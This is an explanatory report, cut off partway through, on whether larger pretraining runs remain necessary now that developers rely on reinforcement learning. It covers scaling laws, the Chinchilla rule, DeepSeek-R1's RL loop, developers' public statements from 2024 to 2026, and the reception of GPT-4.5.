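# Whether new pretraining scale-ups remain necessary after the pivot to reinforcement learning

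## What do pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute, and what counts as a scale-up?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, code and other data, which produces a base model. They then refine the base model, since late 2024 mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a training algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

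For most earlier language models, pretraining used about 100 times more compute than all later training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI. The leading developers then put much of their added compute into reinforcement learning on models of moderate size, and many observers concluded that pretraining runs would stop growing. Whether they were right depends on what each stage does for a model, and on what people mean by scaling up pretraining and by calling it necessary.

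### Pretraining loss

Developers track progress in pretraining by the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token and the first is given, the model makes three predictions. Suppose it assigns these invented probabilities: 0.02 to "really" after "I", 0.20 to "like" after "I really", and 0.05 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of their negative natural logarithms (3.91, 1.61 and 3.00), which is 2.84. If further training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss would fall to 2.61.

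In practice developers average the loss over a large set of held-out data, which the model did not train on. No developer expects a loss of zero, because the model would have to predict every token with certainty, and many words could have followed "I really like". Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is irreducible, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its base models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

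Next-token prediction teaches a model much more than word order, because predicting the next line of a computer program or a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of programming or chemistry. Raschka accordingly describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge, and later training as what lets the model access it. The pretraining loss does not measure every gain in capability, however. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not lower the loss, even though OpenAI credits such reasoning with a drastic increase in capabilities.

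### Scaling laws

The loss falls in a regular way as training grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model) and fitted smooth curves to the results. When compute was spent as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run.

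With an exponent that small, ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11%. From a starting loss of 3.00, three successive tenfold increases would bring it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before for a similar gain. Halving the loss would take about a million times more compute.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives a more general form with a floor: L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α. L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and only the loss above it shrinks by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. The formula is fitted to experiments and may not hold beyond the range that researchers have tried.

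The scaling laws therefore predicted diminishing returns from the start. Someone who says pretraining has reached diminishing returns may mean only that the next tenfold increase is very expensive, which was already clear from the curves in 2020. Or they may be making the new claim that the curve has bent, so that a tenfold increase now yields less improvement than the law predicts.

Loss predicts usefulness less reliably than compute predicts loss. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", in the wording of PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing*. On that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. OpenAI went further in 2026 and predicted that smaller falls in loss would correspond to larger leaps as loss neared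 its floor. OpenAI has an interest in scaling, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence for checking either claim.

### Dividing compute between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per training token. A developer with more compute can therefore train a larger model, use more data, or do some of each. Kaplan's group favoured larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that training tokens should double whenever parameters double. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier group using a single training schedule for all its models.

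To test their rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The rule became known by Chinchilla's name and is associated with its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who keeps to that ratio and has a hundred times more compute can train a model ten times larger on ten times more data.

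The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Because that cost rises with the model's size, a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on far more data than the rule prescribes. RL strengthens that reason, since the model must generate all its practice attempts. In a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, estimated that RL may have led developers to train models 100 times beyond the Chinchilla optimum.

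### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The kind of RL that absorbed the added compute uses tasks whose answers a program can mark as right or wrong. Most of them are in mathematics and code, as Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, notes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek documented one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and repeated a short loop:

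1. The model generated 16 separate attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions, 512 rollouts in all.
2. A program scored each rollout by comparing its final answer with the known one, or by running its code against test cases. Rollouts also earned a reward for following the required format.
3. The algorithm compared each rollout with the other 15 at the same question, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
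4. It then changed the weights so that rollouts above the average became more probable and those below it less so, with limits on how far one step could move the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right attempts get a weight of +1.73 in the update and the wrong ones −0.58. DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, the model's pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had no human-written reasoning to imitate during this training.

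The same arithmetic explains why RL cannot start from a model with random weights. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, none scores above the average, and the algorithm has no correct answer to reinforce. A random model would fail this way on practically every question. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, random guessing would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason every RL run on a language model starts from a pretrained one. They contrast this with AlphaZero, which learned board games from self-play alone. A board game offers few legal moves at each turn, and every game ends in a result the program can learn from.

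RL also has diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, models performance as an S-shaped function of RL compute that eventually levels off. A base model's RL ceiling is the performance it would approach with unlimited RL compute.

### What "scaling pretraining" can mean

Scaling up pretraining can mean using more compute, training a model with more parameters, or producing a base model with a lower loss. These often go together, but not always. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters. Better data and training methods can also lower the loss without more compute or parameters.

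A model's size can mean its total parameters or its active parameters. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which routes each token through only some of the weights, and these are the active parameters. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope gave the example of DeepSeek V3, which has about 700 billion parameters in total and about 37 billion active ones. The computation per token depends on the active parameters, while the memory the model occupies depends on the total. A developer can therefore multiply a model's total size while adding little computation per token.

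The dispute over scale-ups is mostly about compute, because developers have to buy it. A pretraining scale-up is a new pretraining run that uses substantially more compute than the developer's previous ones, usually to train a larger model. A falling loss is weak evidence of a scale-up. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its own losses during 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investment, without saying how much each contributed, and Raschka said he would still love to see the chart of those losses plotted against training FLOP.

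Even compute is hard to count, and there is no settled convention for doing so. Epoch AI counts only the final training run and excludes the experiments that lead up to it, which can understate the compute used to develop a model. It also asks whether the compute used to train a larger model should count towards the total of a smaller model trained on text the larger one generated.

### What "necessary" can mean

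A scale-up might be necessary to match the best models that exist today. A single leading model built with RL on a modest base would be enough to refute that claim.

New pretraining scale-ups might instead be necessary to keep up the pace of progress. Today's models are much weaker evidence on this question, because a developer can make fast gains from a new method for a while and then run out of them. Epoch AI warned of this in 2025, when RL compute was growing much faster than pretraining compute (tenfold every four months, on one estimate) from a small share of the total. Once RL made up most of the compute budget, tripling RL compute would nearly triple the whole budget, so Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

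Or a scale-up might be necessary to make progress at an acceptable price. A developer could perhaps reach a given level of capability with an old base model, through a very large RL run or very long reasoning on each answer, but pretraining a better base might be cheaper.

### The competing views

The argument that frontier progress will stall unless pretraining keeps growing usually rests on the claim that RL does not create new capabilities. OpenAI describes pretraining as the source of new capabilities, and RL and prompting as ways to elicit what is already latent in the base model. Researchers disagree about this. Shen and colleagues cite one group that found RL mainly sharpened habits the base model already had, and another that found it combined old skills into new ones. Even if new capabilities come from a lower loss, better data and algorithms can also lower the loss, so pretraining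 would have to improve, but the runs would not strictly have to grow.

The substitution view is that RL on base models of existing size can replace further pretraining growth. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance, but it warned that the estimate rested on limited data and varied with the benchmark. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, summed up 2025 as a year of "similar sized LLMs but a lot longer RL runs", as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. He also described developers as working through an "overhang", which will eventually run out.

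A middle view treats the two as complements, so that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in small language models that they trained to play chess, and again in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. They fit performance after RL with a formula that helps to pin down the whole disagreement:

R = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute used for RL, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If g were the same for every base model, a developer could always make up for a weaker base by using a fixed multiple of the RL compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points and the better base is worth 20, the weaker base needs 100 times as much RL. In the experiments g rose with the amount of pretraining data, so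 the gap between a weak base and a strong one widens as both receive more RL. If performance levels off at a ceiling set by the base model, then beyond some point no amount of RL will close the gap, and the strict form of the necessity view is right. The formula holds only for runs that have not yet begun to level off, so a good fit to it cannot distinguish a base model that needs a lot of RL compute to improve from one that has nearly reached its ceiling.

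## What have the developers said about the future of pretraining?

Developers' public statements are rarely as exact as that formula. Most speakers did not say whether they meant compute, parameters or loss, and nearly all of them ran or worked for a company with a financial stake in the answer.

### Late 2024: pretraining "as we know it"

The argument began in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models, in a story excerpted by Willison (2024). Anthropic had removed mention of Claude 3.5 Opus, its planned large model, from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said on a podcast that the scaling laws are "empirical regularities" and not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain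 they would. His bet was about the relationship between compute and loss that those laws describe. He also had reason to sound confident, since he could not say when his company's largest model would appear.

Sam Altman posted "there is no wall" on X that same week, without specifying a measure of progress. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model trained with large-scale RL, two months earlier, so the post could have been true even if pretraining had stalled. OpenAI had also just raised billions of dollars from investors who expected progress to continue. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was more guarded at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 4 December. He said that the low-hanging fruit was gone and the hill was getting steeper, though he still expected a lot of progress in 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.0 a week later.

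Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, spoke after all three, so none of them was replying to him. In a talk on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver, he said that "Pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end". The line was widely repeated, and Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* took its title from it. His reason was that computers keep getting faster and clusters larger, but there is only one internet to supply the data.

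Sutskever was predicting only the end of training ever larger models on ever more human-written text. The Chinchilla rule calls for more data with every increase in model size, so a developer with no more text to add cannot follow it. Sutskever did not say that base models would stop improving, and he named synthetic data among the things that might come next.

Sutskever also had a stake in the question. Six months before the talk, he had co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has far less compute than Google or OpenAI and can compete only if ideas matter more than size. But he had built much of his reputation on scale, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, so the talk went against his own record.

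The words "as we know it" soon dropped out of the discussion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* later recalled that headlines that season had declared scaling dead. Understanding AI took the absence of Claude 3.5 Opus and OpenAI's Orion as a sign that a much better large model did not exist. It reasoned that such a model would have found buyers, since OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best version of o1. The research firm SemiAnalysis held that Anthropic had kept Opus back to improve its smaller models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said that its large model was a disappointment.

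### 2025: two axes, then an "age of research"

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it said it was scaling models along two axes, unsupervised learning (meaning pretraining) and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was its example of the first. OpenAI said it had scaled up compute and data and improved the architecture and optimisation, and it expected models with more pretraining to be a stronger foundation for reasoning. This view treats pretraining and RL as complements, and it concerns scale-ups that use more compute. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which was launching a large, expensive model that did no reasoning and that smaller rivals could beat at coding. Describing progress along two axes could make such a model look half finished instead of disappointing.

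Anthropic was also promising bigger runs. In a note that Willison (2025) quoted on 2 March, a writer reported hearing from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The low cost made Anthropic look efficient and the plan for bigger models made it look ambitious, which suited a company that had released the model the week before.

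Microsoft, a latecomer, emphasized efficiency. In August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, a text model trained on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok. In *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said that the craft increasingly lay in choosing the right data and "not wasting any of your flops on unnecessary tokens", by which he meant achieving a lower loss with the same compute. He had an incentive to say this while his runs were a fraction of the size of his competitors', but the Chinchilla result had already shown that such gains are real.

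By the autumn, two former OpenAI employees were defending pretraining, and neither was launching a product. Transformer quoted Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who held that pretraining was not dead and would become attractive again once gains from reasoning slowed to the log-linear returns that the scaling laws describe. He thought RL was still in an early phase of easy gains. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more practical reason: the data centres needed for a hundred times GPT-4's compute take time to build. Both claims were forecasts about compute that the state of the models in 2025 could not settle.

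On 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a co-lead of the Gemini project, posted on X crediting the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training. He disputed the popular belief that scaling was over, called the step up from Gemini 2.5 as large as any his team had seen, and said there were no walls in sight. He did not publish the model's training compute or loss. The post is good evidence that people inside Google thought pretraining was still producing gains, but he wrote it to promote a launch, and it doesn't show whether the improvement came from a larger training run or a better one.

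In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast a week later, Sutskever, by then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, divided the history of the field into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. This claim is broader than the one he made in Vancouver, which rested only on the supply of text, because it covers the whole practice of making progress by scaling up.

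Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists him among leading figures who think scaling is "a dead end", but his words do not go that far. He wants big computers and expects a hundredfold increase to matter, and he is saying that size is no longer the scarce ingredient. The same article quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". LeCun's claim is stronger because it is about what language models can ever become, and he has since founded a company to build an alternative to them.

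At the start of December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the Core Memory podcast that the company had focused so heavily on reasoning that it had lost some of its strength in pretraining, and that it had spent the previous months rebuilding it. He rejected the idea that scaling was dead. Gemini 3 had just put OpenAI under pressure, so Chen had every reason to tell listeners that a remedy was coming. His admission of lost strength is stronger evidence than his forecast because it did not obviously benefit OpenAI. It also suggests that the company's pretraining had slowed partly because its researchers were working on reasoning instead.

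### 2026: the quarrel over what to measure

Scale AI sells training data and practice environments to developers including Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. On 27 February 2026, Chetan Rane, its head of product for agents and RL environments, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

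Rane was describing Scale's orders. Pretraining runs mostly on text that developers collect themselves, so a data supplier would get little pretraining work even if pretraining were growing fast. His figure does not concern a scale-up in any of the three senses, and he is responsible for selling RL environments. Kantrowitz read the figure as a sign that traditional training "has hit some limits", and in his headline he presented one supplier's workload as most AI training. The limits Rane mentioned were those of RL, which he said generalises only to some extent.

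On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay in which OpenAI released its base models' losses. In it, he described RL as drawing out abilities that pretraining had created. He added that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki's claim was about loss, which matters for whether scale-ups remain necessary because better algorithms would lower loss without larger runs. His account of how developers build AI starts with a large computer, and he gave compute part of the credit for the steep gains of 2026. But he thought the change most likely to speed up progress was AI systems doing research on pretraining algorithms, which he said could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. The newsletter thezvi reproduced a simpler version of the argument from his colleague Boaz Barak, who said that clever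 ideas lower the loss and that better models are better at having clever ideas.

Publishing the essay let competitors see where OpenAI stood, as Pachocki acknowledged. But OpenAI also stood to gain from proposing pretraining loss as the best guide to intelligence, because it was doing well on that measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

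Some coverage made Pachocki sound more dismissive of other measures than he was. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, he admitted that AI leaderboards were becoming obsolete. He had written that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and that ways of measuring capability might change quickly. He also listed the weaknesses of his own measure, including that it misses advances made outside pretraining. The limits he proposed would be based on loss and other measurements.

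Suleyman replied on 23 November, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. He said Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative". With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, and he placed the result "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He supported publishing losses but did not endorse Pachocki's theory that new abilities come from pretraining.

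Suleyman had made a stronger claim than this public one five weeks earlier, at a staff meeting on 15 October, though the two may rest on different tests. He told staff that Microsoft had a better base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which drew on a Business Insider report. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, but it also builds its own to reduce its dependence on them, so a close result at lower cost best serves its plans.

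Microsoft was meanwhile spending on pretraining. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes a 38-day run in August and September 2026 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The run produced MAI-Base-2, apparently the same model under a slightly different name, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 80 billion active ones. Microsoft used barely more chips than it had for MAI-1-preview, though they were a newer and faster generation.

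The fullest answer to Pachocki came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. He was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, which helped persuade developers that compute predicts loss. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not reflect capability gains from RL. OpenAI's o3, for example, had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable. He wrote that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", a phrase quoted in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

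According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan also said that better algorithms had become the main source of progress, so a training run's total compute had become a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss. He thought that as AI research became more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and the second author of the 2020 paper, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less.

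These are the strongest statements by any developer against the idea that runs must keep growing, but they have limits. "Most" allows for a few larger runs. The figure covers only single training runs, not experiments or synthetic data generation. Kaplan also said that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and he did not say that pretraining had stopped mattering. Anthropic's losses had fallen sharply during 2026.

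The two scientists' proposals also rest on opposite assumptions about how far RL can replace pretraining. Pachocki's idea of common limits based on loss makes most sense if a developer held at a given loss will struggle to gain new abilities. Kaplan objected that such a developer would turn to heavier RL on smaller base models, an objection that holds only if RL can replace much of pretraining.

Anthropic had commercial and political reasons for McCandlish's disclosure. It had listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and investors like to hear that frontier models are cheaper to train than outsiders suppose. thezvi had expected securities rules to keep the company from discussing its losses until 14 December. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and Anthropic had been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since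 June. The disclosure was useful evidence for that request, although the change would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

According to Faisal's headline, Anthropic says OpenAI's speed limit "won't work". Kaplan named three drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for, and he wanted to keep loss as one of several measures.

### Who changed position

Sutskever's view has changed little since December 2024. His argument widened from a shortage of text to a shortage of ideas, but both times he said that the familiar way of making progress was running out. Amodei's view has not visibly changed either. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He gave no sign that he expected the run to disappoint. The announcement was less of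 a concession than it seemed, because Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month.

OpenAI's account shifted more. In February 2025 it presented pretraining and reasoning as two equally important axes. By November 2026 its chief scientist was saying that new abilities arise in pretraining and that RL draws them out. Chen's interview took place between the two, while OpenAI was rebuilding its pretraining work, and the new emphasis followed months in which its own pretraining loss had fallen quickly. Google's tone also changed. Pichai said the hill was steeper and Vinyals later said there were no walls, but they were speaking on very different occasions. Suleyman has argued for efficient pretraining throughout.

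Anthropic changed its message most on compute. In March 2025 it said that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell short of 10^26 FLOP, and in December 2026 it said that most of its models that year were still below that threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model can be many times larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and remain under 10^26. Still, anyone who took the first to mean runs well past the threshold would have been wrong about most of the models that followed. Kaplan and McCandlish had not abandoned their scaling law, which describes how models improve with more compute when the training method stays the same. They now said that the method had improved so quickly that you could no longer tell much about a model from the size of its run.

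## Did GPT-4.5 show that pretraining had reached diminishing returns?

Many people who concluded that pretraining had stalled were thinking of GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after a training run that probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and reviewers struggled to see what the extra compute had improved.

### The reports about Orion

OpenAI's staff called GPT-4.5 Orion. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that month that Orion had missed the performance OpenAI wanted and that, as of late summer, it fell short on coding questions outside its training data (Bloomberg's story also ran on NDTV).

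Timing explains part of this. Epoch AI estimates that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, so anyone testing Orion in late summer may well have had an unfinished model. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that, according to OpenAI employees, Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion had by then used two and a half times as much as GPT-4, and only a fourfold increase remained. The scaling laws don't predict a large jump from an increase of that size.

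The Wall Street Journal's account in December is harder to dismiss. It reported that OpenAI had worked on Orion, officially named GPT-5, for more than 18 months, and that Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. In the passage that OODAloop quotes, people close to the project described at least two large training runs, each of which hit new problems and fell short of researchers' hopes. At best, they said, Orion beat OpenAI's existing models by too little to justify the cost of running it. The Journal put the computing cost of a six-month training run at around half a billion dollars.

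### Launch, price and withdrawal

OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5, a "research preview", on 27 February 2025. In the first edition of the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it performed below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" statement hours later without explanation. Altman warned on X that the model "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

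Fortune also wrote that GPT-4.5 was the last model OpenAI would build with its old pretraining method. But OpenAI's announced plan was only to stop developing separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, which left it free to pretrain larger models.

OpenAI did not publish the training compute. The system card refers ambiguously to improving on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". In extracts that Lockwood collected from a company talk about the run, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, spoke more clearly of "aiming for another 10x jump". Epoch AI's hardware estimate is consistent with a tenfold increase. It assumes 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that, the total is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 6 to 27 times Epoch AI's figure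 for GPT-4. At Epoch AI's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Middle values give about $430 million, close to the Journal's figure.

When GPT-4.5 launched, OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compared this with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o and $15 and $60 for o1. GPT-4.5's price was closer to that of GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, when OpenAI charged $30 and $60 for the standard version and $60 and $120 for the one that accepted longer inputs. By May 2024 it was selling GPT-4o for about a tenth of that. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that the new model's price would fall in the same way once newer chips arrived.

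Memory was probably a large part of the problem. One commenter estimates that GPT-4.5 has about 7 trillion total parameters, which would take up about 7 terabytes at one byte each. The best Nvidia servers widely available at the time held 1.5 terabytes, so each copy of the model would have needed at least five of them. GB200 racks, which hold 13.7 terabytes each, were only then reaching data centres.

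In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o, its smaller general-purpose model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The table gives OpenAI's own scores as percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
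| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming tasks) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark compared, by a wide margin in science and mathematics. It also made far fewer factual errors. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. But o3-mini, which cost a small fraction as much, did much better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on SWE-bench.

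Reviewers were lukewarm about GPT-4.5. Interconnects found no clear jump in measured capabilities and judged the model good but not worth paying more for. Most people in Karpathy's polls preferred GPT-4o's writing to GPT-4.5's. Interconnects suspected that OpenAI had trained the latest GPT-4o partly on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, the polls compared GPT-4.5 with a model that had learned from it. The Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company. By contrast, a member of the team that built GPT-4.5 said in the company talk that people liked the model much more than the team had expected, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary.

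On 14 April 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 on 14 July from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. It recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement. Techzine reported that, according to a spokesperson, GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 in important areas at a much lower cost, and OpenAI wanted to prioritise future models. Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5. One developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that in his tests GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o but "far from 4.5-preview". Altman had said at GPT-4.5's launch that the company was "out of GPUs". The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to serve in 2025, but it doesn't show much about how far pretraining had improved the model.

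### The pessimistic reading

Lockwood called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Its team said it took about two years of work and, at times, almost all of OpenAI's effort. It cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a much cheaper reasoning model beat it at mathematics and at fixing code.

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum essay, adds the example of xAI's Grok 3, which reportedly used another large increase in compute and also disappointed. It argues that the many people who came to expect rapid AI progress because pretraining kept beating expectations should move back towards their earlier views by a similar amount if it stops doing so. This reasoning is sound if pretraining did fall short of the scaling laws, a question the essay sets aside.

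McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, drew a more limited conclusion in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). Because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, he inferred that "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute" at that moment. Pretraining can return less than RL for the same spending and still deliver exactly what the 2020 curves predicted.

### Unequal comparisons

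OpenAI had trained o1 and o3-mini, but not GPT-4.5, with large-scale RL to reason before answering. A fair test of pretraining would give the same RL to GPT-4.5 and a smaller base model and compare them. OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so outsiders could only compare GPT-4.5 to smaller models that had received this training.

GPT-4o was also a hard baseline to beat because it had benefited from two years of better data and training methods. A commenter on the forum essay estimated that some of the models people were comparing with GPT-4.5 had already used about four times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much as those models. He thought GPT-4.5 was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

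A tenfold increase in compute should also bring only a modest gain. OpenAI's earlier generations were about a hundred times apart in compute, and a member of the GPT-4.5 team confirmed in the talk that the company numbers its models by that convention. Because the scaling laws are logarithmic, ten times the compute is half a generation, so "4.5" was the right number. This defence is weaker if OpenAI hoped for more than half a generation. It may have, since the Journal called the project GPT-5 and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

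### Chow's extrapolation from Llama 3

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, Trevor Chow estimated how well a model with GPT-4.5's compute should score. He needed models that differed in little besides pretraining compute, so he used the eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. He assumed that Meta's methods had barely improved in that time. He then fitted the relationship between compute and benchmark scores across the eight models and extrapolated it to GPT-4.5.

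To place GPT-4.5 on the line he first had to estimate GPT-4's compute, and he did so in three ways:

- Reports gave GPT-4 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that makes 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
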